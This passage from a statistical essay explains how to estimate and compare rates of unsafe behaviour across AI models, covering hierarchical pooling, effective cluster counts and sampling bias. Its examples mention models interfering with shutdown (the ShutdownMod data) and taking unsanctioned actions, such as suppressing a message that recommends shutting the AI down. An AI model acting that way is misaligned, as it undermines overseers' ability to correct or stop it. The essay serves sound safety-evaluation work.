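and assumes that the model effects $a_g$, the prompt effects $b_p$ and the interactions $c_{gp}$ are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero and variances $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$. Each run is then an independent draw that comes out unsafe with probability $\pi_{gp}$.

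The left-hand side is the log-odds of unsafe behaviour. The three effects from the crossed decomposition now add up on the log-odds scale, so no combination of them can give a probability below 0 or above 1. The scale also suits rare behaviour. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Propensity Inference* that going from 1 to 2%, from 5 to 10% or from 33 to 50% roughly doubles the odds.

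Trials of the same model are correlated because they share $a_g$, and trials on the same prompt are correlated because they share $b_p$. The equation therefore accounts for the correlation that shared prompts create between models, which clustering by model does not. But it also assumes normal effects and independent runs, neither of which a clustered standard error requires.

Most AI evaluators who use such models fit them by Bayesian methods. They start with a prior, a distribution over the values they consider plausible for each unknown quantity before seeing the data. They then combine the prior with the data to get the posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability.

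### Partial pooling, step by step

A hierarchical model pulls each AI model's estimated rate towards the group average, more strongly for AI models with few trials. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The arithmetic is simpler if the AI models' rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1, instead of a normal distribution on the log-odds scale.

Suppose tests of many earlier models have shown that rates average $m = 4\%$, with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 3.84 percentage points. For a beta distribution, this knowledge is worth as much as

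$$k = \frac{m(1-m)}{\tau^2} - 1 = 25$$

extra trials with one unsafe outcome among them. If a new model has $n_g$ trials, its own rate gets the weight $n_g/(n_g+25)$, and the group's 4% gets the rest.

| Model | Trials | Unsafe | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.29 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0.29 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.80 | 12.8% |
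| 4 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 0.98 | 14.7% |

Model 1 has the highest observed rate, but two unsafe outcomes in ten trials could easily be due to chance, and after partial pooling its estimate is lower than those for models 3 and 4. Model 2's estimate rises from zero for the same reason. Models 3 and 4 have the same observed rate, but model 3's estimate changes more because it has fewer trials.

In a real study the evaluator doesn't know $m$ and $\tau$, and has to estimate them from the same trials, together with every model's rate. A Bayesian fit also averages over plausible values of $m$ and $\tau$. The logistic version has no such simple formula, but works the same way.

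Partial pooling helps most when there is little data per group. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how evenly language models perform across languages, uses a hierarchical model partly because many combinations of language and benchmark have only one trial. Partial pooling would change the ShutdownMod estimates very little. A beta prior with the same spread as the seven models' rates counts as much as about 16 trials, and each model has nearly 3,000, so its own rate would get more than 99% of the weight.

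### Three rates that are easy to confuse

One fitted hierarchical model can produce intervals for the average rate of the tested AI models, for the average rate in the population they came from, and for the rate of one new AI model. A safety team about to receive an eighth AI model needs the last of these intervals.

A new model's rate is the population average plus the model's own deviation from it. The deviation has variance $\tau^2$, the between-model variance. The evaluator also has to estimate the population average from $G$ models, which adds about $\tau^2/G$ if each model has many trials. The error in predicting a new model's rate therefore has variance

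$$\tau^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{G}\right),$$

which is $G+1$ times the variance for the population average. With seven models, the prediction interval is $\sqrt 8$, or 2.8, times as wide. The table uses the standard deviation of 4.65 points between ShutdownMod's models and the multiplier of 2.447 for seven clusters.

| Rate of interest | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Average of the seven tested models | 2.9 to 4.4% at most |
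| Average of a population of such models | −0.6 to 8.0% |
| One new model | −8.5 to 15.9% |

Testing more models narrows the interval for the population average but barely narrows the prediction interval for a new model. With 700 models and the same spread, the population average would be known to within about 0.3 points either way, while the prediction interval for model 701 would still extend about 9 points either way. The narrower interval does not help someone decide whether to deploy model 701.

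The negative limits come from treating rates as normally distributed. Limits calculated on the log-odds scale never convert to negative rates, but they can be mistaken for limits on the average rate. Standard software reports an interval for $\mu$, which converts to the rate of a typical model on a typical prompt. For a rare behaviour, that rate can be far below the average. The seven models in ShutdownMod have an average log-odds of about −4.5, which converts to 1.0%, but the average of their rates is 3.7%. The log-odds calculation adds half an outcome to each count of safe and unsafe trials, a standard correction that keeps the log-odds finite for Fable 5, whose rate is zero.

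### What evaluators gain from it

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES on data with very unequal counts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all 8,025 answers gives 78%, because most of them are from reasoning items. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance falls midway between the two domains, and its interval is wide enough to span both. If the two domains were two AI models, pooling would weight each model by its number of trials, while the hierarchical estimate would weight the models about equally.

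Averaging the two domain scores is enough to get the midpoint. A hierarchical model adds an interval, but an interval for overall performance based on only two domains must rely on assumptions.

The gains are easier to see with several levels of data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared four ways of computing uncertainty:

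- ordinary ("naive") confidence intervals
- a bootstrap that resamples individual items
- a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters
- hierarchical Bayesian models, available in the HiBayES software

The comparison covered two analyses of question-and-answer benchmarks and one of an agentic benchmark, where the researchers also varied how much data each method received. Methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased performance estimates, which could make models appear to differ significantly when they did not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models gave the most stable results on the agentic benchmark. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

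Stable estimates are useful when each run is expensive, but they can still be inaccurate, because pulling estimates towards a common value makes them more stable whether or not that value is right. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) shows the same trade-off in a comparison of two models on three tasks, one of which has few questions. The bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy ran from −5.9 to 1.0 points, which includes zero, so it failed to detect a real difference. A hierarchical model reduced the noise from the small task, but it relied on prior information about performance on the tasks.

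A hierarchical analysis can also test whether repeated runs are independent draws. Luettgau and colleagues examined four language models on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with ten attempts at each task. Agents often passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. A beta-binomial distribution, which lets the chance of success vary, fitted these results much better than the binomial. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same on the mathematics test AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. An evaluator who assumed a binomial distribution would treat the repeated runs as more informative than they are.

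### Narrower intervals at the price of assumptions

The NIST technical report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) gives the plainest account of the trade-off between precision and assumptions. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 frontier language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They used those results and simulated data to compare simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, the class that includes the logistic equation above.

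The usual standard error of a simple average gives intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it treats the fixed questions as a random sample. The same intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, and running each question several times narrows them. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model narrowed them further and left the accuracy estimates about the same.

NIST cautions that the mixed model must be well specified. If the actual distribution of question difficulty is very different from the assumed one, the model's narrower intervals may overstate precision. Researchers can detect this failure in simulated data, where they know the true accuracy, but not in real benchmark data, because nobody knows how an AI model would score on every similar question. A narrower interval on real data is therefore not evidence of a better one.

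Mixed models offer some checks and separate sources of variation that an average hides. The tested models scored roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about formal fallacies. Their results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than on the fallacy task. An evaluator with money for more trials should therefore favor new questions for the table task and repeated runs for the fallacy task.

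Sometimes nobody has recorded which prompts belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from the wording. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then proceed as follows:

1. Draw a possible number of groups from a prior.
2. Sort the prompts into that many groups by the similarity of their embeddings.
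3. Estimate one attack success rate for each group, starting from a uniform prior.
4. Average the group rates, with every group counting equally.
5. Repeat this many times, giving more weight to groupings that explain the results better.

They applied the method to four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. They ran each set 25 times on two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. The method's average error in predicting held-out results was 4 to 73% lower than that of methods that ignored the groups. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

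Grouping near-duplicate prompts also narrowed the gap between Mamba and Pythia on attacks that try to elicit terminal control codes. The success rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia when each prompt was counted separately, but 26% and 24% when near-duplicates were grouped.

The new intervals need careful reading, however, because they estimate something different. The ordinary interval treats the prompts as a sample, while the new one describes the average over only the groups in the benchmark. This is why Mamba's interval on those attacks shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%, although the analysis found fewer independent prompts than before. For a claim about similar attacks in general, fewer independent prompts should make the interval wider. Llewellyn and colleagues also assume that all prompts in a group have exactly the same success rate, and they suggest relaxing this assumption in future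 work.

### Few models and the choice of prior

When a hierarchical model is used to generalize from a handful of AI models, its weakest point is the between-model variance. Every statement about untested models depends on this variance, and seven models give very little information about it. If rates were normally distributed, ShutdownMod's observed standard deviation of 4.65 points would be compatible with a true value from about 3 to 10 points. Within that range, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

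Hardy and colleagues ran into this problem in their study of agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the posterior for the variance between agents had a mean of 0.27, higher than its median of 0.19 because a long tail of larger values remained plausible. On several benchmarks, the 95% interval for the variance between models included zero, so the data were consistent with no true differences between the models.

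A narrow prior can make a hierarchical model underestimate the spread between domains. In the Claude example, Luettgau and colleagues gave this spread a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The two domain scores, 47% and 84%, have a standard deviation of 1.26 on that scale. By a rough calculation, the most plausible spread given the prior and these scores is about 0.35. The prior has little effect on the estimates for the two observed domains, because thousands of answers outweigh it, but it would distort a prediction for a third. Under the fitted spread, a new domain would rarely score as low as 47% or as high as 84%, even though those are the only two scores observed.

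In another example, the same framework uses that prior for the spread between AI models. It would be badly wrong for ShutdownMod, because a standard deviation of 0.2 around a typical rate of 4% puts two thirds of models between 3.3% and 4.8%, while the actual rates run from 0% to 11.7%.

Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior is at least an explicit assumption, which other researchers can criticise. They also recommend prior predictive checks, in which the evaluator simulates results from the prior alone and judges whether they look reasonable. Anyone who has tested several models would catch the mistake just described with such a check, because the simulated models would be far too similar. The check would help less in choosing between two reasonable priors that give different prediction intervals.

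*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes fitting the model with a family of priors and reporting the widest credible interval that any of them produces. This interval reflects uncertainty about the prior but is less precise, and someone still has to choose the family. Hardy and colleagues recommend comparing several estimation methods. In their data, Bayesian estimates attributed 1 to 11% of the variation to interactions between tasks and models, while a method based on distances between observations attributed 40 to 57%. They prefer the Bayesian figures, but say that when methods disagree about which sources of variation matter most, the benchmark has too little data to settle the question.

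More trials don't solve the problem if the number of clusters stays small. Järviniemi and colleagues used the HiBayES software to study what makes models take unsanctioned actions, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting the AI down. They collected 628,653 samples, but from only 23 models in 11 test environments. Samples per model ranged from 7,557 for GPT-5 to 60,281 for Llama 3.3 70B, because they collected more samples where they expected to learn more.

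They then reweighted the data so that every model counted equally, a step they call "somewhat unprincipled". A fuller hierarchical model would have handled the unequal counts by treating a model's sensitivity in each environment as a draw from a distribution around its overall sensitivity. They decided against it because narrow intervals would have required many more than 11 environments. Even in the simpler analysis, they left six of the 23 models out of one comparison because those models' results largely reflected the prior.

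### Rates near zero

Many of the cells in that study contained no unsanctioned behaviour. GPT-5 had none in 10 of the 11 environments and a rate of 30% in the other. A result of 0 out of 350 puts an upper limit on the true rate, but it is consistent with both one in a thousand and one in a million. Those rates are far apart on the log-odds scale, and where the estimate falls between them depends on the prior.

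The shape of the distribution matters as much as its spread. A normal distribution fitted to the models' log-odds gives a perverse result on ShutdownMod when we use the half-outcome correction and treat the fitted mean and standard deviation as exact. Without Fable 5, the other six models average 4.3%, and the fitted population average is 5.2%. Adding Fable 5, which complied every time, lowers the observed average to 3.7% but raises the fitted population average to 6.0%.

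This happens because a normal distribution is symmetric. Fable 5's very low log-odds widen the fitted distribution in both directions, which increases the share of hypothetical models with very high rates. Under the fitted normal distribution, about 2.5% of models would misbehave in more than half of their trials, although none of the seven exceeded 12%. A beta distribution matched to the mean and spread of the same seven rates keeps the average at 3.7% and puts 2.5% of models above a rate of about 17%.

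Defenders of hierarchical models would answer that evaluators can compare such alternatives and keep whichever predicts better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which tested whether AI helps beginners with five laboratory tasks, compared four statistical models this way and chose a hierarchical one. It used leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each candidate on how well it predicts an observation left out of the fit. But to choose a distribution for AI models, an evaluator would have to leave out whole AI models instead of single trials. With seven AI models, the evaluator would have only seven predictions to score, too few to learn much about the top 2.5% of the distribution.

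A more modest remedy is to rely on the part of the result that the data determine. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) did this at the opposite extreme, where agents chose the same option in 100% of trials. The point estimates for those cells depended partly on the prior, so the paper based its conclusions about them on the bound of the credible interval that the data determined. Similarly, a safety evaluator can report an upper limit on the rate for a model that never misbehaved.

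### Model effects are still independent

Like clustering by model, the logistic equation assumes that the models are independent draws. Its prompt effects account for shared prompts, but it has no term for similarity between models trained by the same developer. When two models behave alike for that reason, the fit treats them as two independent pieces of evidence about the population, although together they provide little more than one, so the interval for the population average is too narrow.

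Luettgau and colleagues suggest that models from the same developer or family may perform similarly. A hierarchical model can represent this by adding a developer effect $d$ to the equation, shared by all of that developer's models, but estimating the variance of $d$ requires several developers with at least two models each. ShutdownMod has seven models, each from a different developer, so its data can't separate the developer's effect from the individual model's.

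## Unequal numbers of trials per model

ShutdownMod's seven models have nearly equal numbers of trials, so its pooled rate and its model-weighted average almost agree. Other datasets are much less even. An evaluator may run a cheap model a hundred times as often as an expensive one, or collect logs in which a few busy deployments supply most of the tasks. The pooled rate may then depend almost entirely on one or two models, which makes it an imprecise estimate for models in general. It may also be a biased estimate of the average model's rate, because the models with the most trials may be unusually safe or dangerous.

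Yomakou, Taamouti and Tsyawo (2026) point out in *Z-Estimation under Unignorably Large Clusters* that these problems can occur together but neither implies the other. If a cheap model gets most of the trials and is neither safer nor more dangerous than average, the pooled rate is right on average but very imprecise. If dangerous models always get more trials, the pooled rate is too high by about the same amount no matter how many models the study includes.

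### The effective number of clusters

Suppose the models are a random sample, their true rates have variance $\tau^2$, and each model has enough trials for its own rate to be known almost exactly. The pooled rate is then close to $\sum_g (n_g/n)P_g$, and its variance is

$$\tau^2\,\frac{\sum_g n_g^2}{n^2} .$$

With $G$ equal clusters the variance would be $\tau^2/G$. The unequal study is therefore as precise as a study with

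$$G_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_g n_g^2}$$

equal clusters. This is the effective number of clusters. It also equals $G/(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$, where CV is the standard deviation of the trial counts divided by their mean.

Take a study of 20 models in which one model has 100,000 trials and the other 19 have 1,000 each. The total is 119,000, and

$$G_{\text{eff}} = \frac{119{,}000^2}{100{,}000^2 + 19 \times 1{,}000^2} = 1.41 .$$

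If the models vary as much as ShutdownMod's do, with a standard deviation of 4.65 points, the pooled rate has a standard error of 3.9 points. Discarding 99,000 of the large model's trials would reduce that standard error to about 1.0 point. This helps because the extra trials make only that model's rate more precise, while increasing its weight in the average.

The clustered standard error does not reflect this problem, because it is calculated from deviations from the pooled rate, which here is mostly the large model's own rate. If that model's rate is 10 points above the average of the other 19, the pooled rate is 8.4 points above that average, so the large model deviates from the pooled rate by only 1.6 points. The clustered standard error would typically be about 0.7 points instead of the correct 3.9. If the models' true rates are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would contain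 the population average only about 10% of the time.

### When the standard error itself is unreliable

Even without such an extreme imbalance, a standard error that depends on a few clusters varies a lot from study to study. Carter, Schnepel and Steigerwald (2017) developed a more general effective number to measure this, which Lee and Steigerwald (2018), in *Inference for clustered data*, explain and implement in software. Let $\gamma_g$ be the amount that cluster $g$ contributes to the variance of the estimate, and $\bar\gamma$ the average contribution. Then

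$$G^* = \frac{G}{1+\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac1G\sum_g\left(\frac{\gamma_g-\bar\gamma}{\bar\gamma}\right)^2 .$$

If every cluster contributes equally, $\Gamma$ is zero and $G^* = G$. Contributions can differ because clusters differ in size, in within-cluster dependence or, in a regression, in their explanatory variables.

Some algebra turns $G^*$ into $(\sum_g\gamma_g)^2/\sum_g\gamma_g^2$. For a pooled rate, $\gamma_g$ is proportional to the variance of the model's count of unsafe outcomes. When trials of the same model are perfectly correlated, that variance grows with $n_g^2$, and

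$$G^* = \frac{\left(\sum_g n_g^2\right)^2}{\sum_g n_g^4} .$$

When trials within a model are independent, the variance grows with $n_g$, and $G^*$ becomes $n^2/\sum_g n_g^2$, the same expression as $G_{\text{eff}}$. Under strong dependence, $G_{\text{eff}}$ therefore describes the precision of the pooled rate but overstates the reliability of the standard error. In the 20-model example, $G^*$ under perfect correlation is 1.004.

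Lee and Steigerwald recommend calculating $G^*$ assuming perfect correlation, as a worst case. Estimating the correlation from the residuals would distort the test, because the same residuals would determine both the test statistic and its critical value. They report that tests using normal critical values have about the right false-positive rate when the true $G^*$ exceeds 25. They advise using those values only when the estimated $G^*$ is at least 50.

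The paper's main example is a study of how divorce laws affect women's employment, with 51 clusters (the US states and Washington DC) that range from 3 to 3,552 observations. Based on cluster sizes alone, the effective number of clusters is 13 under perfect within-cluster correlation and 20 under none, even though the dataset meets the rule of thumb that 50 clusters are enough.

### Heavy-tailed trial counts

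Adding clusters usually raises the effective number, but not by enough if larger samples keep bringing in larger clusters. Chiang and colleagues study this case by treating cluster sizes as random draws. They describe the tail of the distribution of cluster totals by an index $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. When $\alpha$ is below 2, the share of clusters with a total above $t$ falls roughly like $t^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1.25$, for example, doubling $t$ reduces that share to about 42% of its previous value, and the totals have infinite variance.

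They prove that the usual ratio of error to clustered standard error is approximately normal in large samples if and only if $\alpha = 2$. Their simplest example is an average in which all observations in a cluster are identical, so cluster $g$ contributes $n_gY_g$ to the sum, where $Y_g$ is the cluster's deviation from the population mean. If the cluster size $n_g$ is independent of $Y_g$, the variance of that contribution is $\mathrm E[n_g^2]\operatorname{var}(Y_g)$, which is infinite if $\alpha$ is below 2. The largest contribution then remains a noticeable part of the sum however many clusters there are, but a normal limit requires it to become negligible.

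*PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (2026) calls the same mechanism the "one-large-jump principle" and argues that clustering does not restore valid inference for trade data. Trade outcomes can themselves be enormous, but in an AI evaluation scored 0 or 1, the heavy tail has to come from the trial counts. The mechanism also requires dependence within clusters. Chiang and colleagues show that if observations within a cluster are independent, the average still has a normal limit even with heavy-tailed cluster sizes.

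The false positive rate rises as $\alpha$ falls further below 2. A test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 5.3% of the time at $\alpha = 1.75$, 8.7% at 1.5 and 25% at 1.25. These are large-sample figures, so more clusters would not improve them.

They also affect how to read the audit of 31 economics articles, which rejected a normal limit in 24 (16 of 21 in the *American Economic Review* and 8 of 10 in *Econometrica*). The test checks whether $\alpha$ is below 2, and the audit counts an article as a rejection if any of its regressions fails. This is good evidence that the standard theory often doesn't apply, but it doesn't show that three quarters of the articles report badly wrong intervals, since an $\alpha$ of 1.75 would hardly affect the intervals.

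### Why bootstraps fail, and two remedies

The two standard cluster bootstraps are also inconsistent when $\alpha$ is below 2, so replacing the normal approximation with either of them does not solve the problem. The pairs cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters with replacement. In the 20-model example, 36% of the resamples would leave out the large model, and their pooled rate would be an average over the small ones. Nearly all the other resamples would have pooled rates close to the large model's observed rate. No resample could contain a different large model with a different rate, which is the main thing that would change if someone repeated the study.

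The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster and randomly flips the signs of the residual totals, so the largest deviation appears at full size in every resample. In most applications its influence fades as the number of clusters grows, but it never fades if the tail is heavy enough.

Lee and Steigerwald recommend the wild bootstrap when the effective number of clusters is below 50. Simulations by Chiang and colleagues support this advice when the imbalance is moderate. With 50 clusters and $\alpha$ above about 1.6, the wild bootstrap had better coverage than the other conventional methods. When $\alpha$ was lower, it did worse than normal intervals based on a jackknife standard error, and all the conventional methods had coverage well below 95%.

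In January 2025 Chiang and colleagues proposed two remedies. Score subsampling keeps the pooled rate and its clustered standard error but replaces the multipliers −1.96 and 1.96:

1. Draw $b$ different clusters, where $b$ is much smaller than $G$.
2. Compute their pooled rate, subtract the full-sample rate, and divide by the subsample's own clustered standard error.
3. Repeat many times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the new multipliers.

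Each subsample is a small study with its own largest cluster, so the ratios have the same kind of non-normal distribution as the full-sample ratio. The evaluator does not need to know $\alpha$. To choose $b$, Chiang and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and picking one around which the multipliers hardly change. In their simulations, subsampling came closest to 95% coverage for every tail index they tried. But it needs many clusters, and enough large ones for the subsamples to have different largest clusters, so it would not help in the 20-model example.

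The other remedy is to weight each observation by $1/n_g$. For a safety rate, this turns the pooled rate into the model-weighted average, and its standard error is based on the spread of the models' own rates. In another set of simulations, Chiang and colleagues estimated a treatment effect from 50 clusters. The table gives the false-positive rates of nominal 5% tests that use either the clustered standard error or a jackknife version of it.

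| Tail exponent of cluster sizes | Conventional | Conventional, jackknife | Reweighted | Reweighted, jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.5% | 7.2% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 27.2% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 6.8% |

Reweighting removes the effect of the tail, and the remaining excess over 5% comes from the modest number of clusters. The treatment effect was the same in large and small clusters in these simulations, so reweighting could not change the effect being estimated.

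In an October 2025 revision, Chiang and colleagues instead recommend a new cluster score bootstrap. Yomakou and colleagues note that the revision leaves out reweighting, and develop that method further for clusters of any size.

### What one large model can never reveal

If one model keeps a fixed share of the trials as the total grows, no consistent estimate of the variance exists, so better methods cannot fully solve the problem. Kojevnikov and Song prove this by adding a small shock that all trials in the large cluster share. With $n$ trials in a single cluster, they let the correlation between any two trials be as high as $1/n$. For 100,000 trials that is 0.00001, but it doubles the variance of the average because there are about five billion pairs of trials. No test can reliably distinguish this correlation from independence using data from that cluster, however many trials it contains.

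They also prove that if the whole sample is one such cluster, no test with a controlled false-positive rate is certain to detect a wrong value of the mean, even in the limit. Such a test exists with two large clusters, because the difference between their averages roughly indicates how much cluster averages vary. The test requires each cluster's average to be approximately normal around the common mean.

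That is little help when AI models have lasting differences. If each model's average is almost exactly its true rate, the normality assumption requires the true rates themselves to be normally distributed. ShutdownMod's rates do not look normal, with four of the seven close to zero and one near 12%. Even if the assumption held, two equally weighted models would require a multiplier of 12.7, from the t distribution with one degree of freedom, instead of 1.96.

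### How unequal the counts are in practice

Designed evaluations can avoid this problem by running every model on the same tests. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ImpasseBench, which measures whether coding agents stop when a fault in their environment blocks the task. Each model ran 1,211 combinations of task and fault, including tasks with no fault, with each of two versions of the agents' tools. The full grid is 19,376 runs and the study reports 19,371, so the effective number of clusters is almost exactly eight.

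The number of trials per model can vary more in evaluations without a fixed grid. In Järviniemi and colleagues' study of unsanctioned actions, the most heavily sampled model had about eight times as many samples as the least sampled one. Even so, $G_{\text{eff}}$ for the 23 models is at least 12, regardless of how many samples the other 21 had.

Logs from real deployments are likely to be much more uneven. Chiang and colleagues cite research showing that the sizes of firms and cities follow power laws. An AI developer's customers include firms of very different sizes, and their usage may well follow a similar pattern. *Linear Regression* (2026) gives an example from the Indian state of Tripura in which one of 50 clusters is far larger than the rest.

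The auditor who sampled 400 deployments would face a severe version of the problem if they scored every logged task instead of 50 from each deployment. If the task counts followed Zipf's law, the second-busiest deployment would have half as many tasks as the busiest, the third-busiest would have a third as many, and so on. The busiest deployment would then supply 15% of all the tasks.

| Data | Clusters | $n^2/\sum n_g^2$ | $G^*$ under perfect correlation |
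|---|---|---|---|
| ImpasseBench | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| ShutdownMod | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Women's employment, by US state | 51 | 20 | 13 |
| Hypothetical: one model with 100,000 trials, 19 with 1,000 | 20 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Hypothetical: 400 deployments under Zipf's law | 400 | 26 | 2.5 |

If the number of tasks per deployment follows Zipf's law, scoring every task would give the same precision as 26 deployments of equal size, and the standard error would depend mostly on the two or three largest deployments. Scoring 50 tasks from each deployment raises the effective number of deployments to 400 and takes far less work.

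### When trial counts depend on behaviour

Dominance is not a problem for a fixed list of models, but the choice of weights still matters, especially if the evaluator runs more trials on suspicious models.

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 trials on each of ten models, and another 9,000 on any model with more than ten unsafe outcomes. Two models have a true rate of 5% and the other eight have a true rate of 0.1%. The first two will almost certainly get 10,000 trials each and the others 1,000 each. The expected total is 1,008 unsafe outcomes in 28,000 trials, so the pooled rate is 3.6%, but the average of the ten models' rates is 1.1%.

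The gap between the two averages has an exact formula. Writing $\bar n$ for the average number of trials per model and $\bar p_{\text{model}}$ for the model-weighted average,

$$\hat p - \bar p_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{G\,\bar n}\sum_g (n_g-\bar n)(\hat p_g - \bar p_{\text{model}}) .$$

The right-hand side is the covariance between trial counts and rates, divided by the average trial count. In this example it is 2.5 points, and it would be the same with 200 dangerous models and 800 safe ones.

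Yomakou and colleagues explain the choice as two ways of picking a trial at random. Trial weighting corresponds to picking from the whole pool, and model weighting to picking a model first and then one of its trials. Neither is wrong, and both estimate the same rate if every model has the same expected rate. But the mix of models in the pool often reflects only how the evaluator divided the testing budget. An evaluator who wants to estimate the share of real interactions that are unsafe should weight each model by its usage. If the two dangerous models handle 2% of all traffic, and the test prompts resemble real use, that share is about 0.2%.

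*Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (Bugni, Canay and colleagues, 2022) shows that the choice of weighting can reverse a conclusion. In its example, half of all classrooms have 40 students and half have 10. A treatment raises every student's outcome by 1 in the large classrooms and lowers it by 2 in the small ones. The average effect is −0.5 if every classroom counts equally and +0.4 if every student does.

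A pooled estimate may match neither figure, because it depends on how many students the researchers sample from each classroom. If they sample 20 students from each large classroom and all 10 from each small one, the pooled effect is zero. Bugni and colleagues surveyed the cluster experiments that one applied economics journal published from 2018 to 2022. They found that as many as a third used an analysis that might not recover either target.

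Their solution is to average the outcomes within each cluster and then combine those averages with weights that suit the question. An AI evaluator can do the same by estimating each model's rate and weighting the rates equally or by usage. The number of trials then affects only the precision of each rate. Under this method, the choice of which units to sample can depend on a cluster's size and other observed characteristics, but not on the outcomes. An evaluator may therefore run more trials on a model because of earlier reports about it.

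Adding trials after seeing the first 1,000 results breaks that rule. This does almost no harm in the ten-model example, because a model with a 5% rate practically always passes the threshold and a model with a 0.1% rate practically never does. The harm is greater when the number of trials depends on a few lucky or unlucky outcomes.

### Testing that stops at the first failure

A safety tester may stop as soon as a model misbehaves, since one failure is enough to show that the behaviour is possible. If trials are independent with rate $p$, the number of trials $N$ until the first failure averages $1/p$. The model's observed rate is then $1/N$, with expected value

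$$\mathrm E\!\left[\frac1N\right] = \frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p} .$$

If testing stops at a model's first failure, the observed failure rate averages 15.8% for a true rate of 5% and 0.69% for a true rate of 0.1%. Early failures cause this bias. A model with a true rate of 0.1% that fails on its third trial gets an observed rate of 33%, whereas an observed rate can never be more than 0.1 percentage points too low for that model.

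Pooling the trials produces an error in the opposite direction. The pooled failure rate is too low because safer models stay in testing longer and so supply most of the trials. In the ten-model example, the two dangerous models would need about 20 trials each to fail once, and the eight safer ones about 1,000 each. The pooled rate would be ten failures in an expected 8,040 trials, or 0.12%, while the true average is 1.1%. Averaging the models' observed rates would give 3.7% in expectation.

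Adding more models doesn't fix either figure. As the number of models grows, the pooled rate approaches the harmonic mean of the true rates (one divided by the average of $1/p$), which is dominated by the safest models. A clustered interval could have accurate coverage for that harmonic mean, but few people would want to estimate it.

The simplest solution is to fix the number of trials in advance. If testing must stop early, the evaluator can stop at the $r$-th failure, with $r$ at least 2. The estimated failure rate is then $(r-1)/(N-1)$, where $N$ is now the total number of trials. This estimate is unbiased for each model, so a model-weighted average of these estimates is also unbiased.

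### Giving every model equal weight

Weighting models equally keeps a model with many trials from dominating the average. In the study with one model at 100,000 trials, it raises the effective number of clusters from 1.4 to 20, ignoring the noise in each model's own rate. For a behaviour with an average rate of 3.6%, the model-weighted average would be more precise than the trial-weighted average unless the standard deviation of the models' true rates were below about 0.14 percentage points, far less than in ShutdownMod.

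The weakness of equal weighting is that a model with very few trials has as much influence as any other. Suppose nine models have 1,000 trials each, a tenth has only ten, and all ten models have a true rate of 1%. Sampling error in the tenth model alone would give the equally weighted average a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.09 points from the other nine models combined. The total standard error is 0.33 points. Pooling all the trials would reduce it to 0.10 points, less than a third as much.

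An intermediate choice is to weight each model by $1/(\tau^2 + v/n_g)$, where $v$ is the variance of a single trial within a model. This gives less weight to models with few trials and about equal weight to those with many, much as partial pooling does. However, the evaluator has to estimate $\tau^2$, and if trial counts depend on behaviour, the result is neither the trial-weighted nor the model-weighted average.

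Some evaluators might prefer to cap the number of trials by randomly discarding the excess from large clusters. Chiang and colleagues warn that this introduces bias if outcomes depend on cluster size. In the ten-model example, capping every model at 1,000 trials changes the expected pooled rate from 3.6% to 1.1%. This change is a bias only if the evaluator wants to estimate the original, trial-weighted rate. Equal weighting has the same effect as capping without discarding data.

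Neither method prevents a model from dominating because of its behaviour, as Qwen 3.8 27B does in ShutdownMod.

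## Few models and rare behaviour

A typical safety evaluation has between five and 20 models. That is too few for limit theorems to guarantee anything, because they describe what happens as the number of clusters grows without bound. Most corrections for small numbers of clusters rely instead on an assumption about how rates vary across models. These assumptions are least plausible when the behaviour is rare, because most models then have rates near zero while one or two may have much higher ones.

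### Why the standard error is too small

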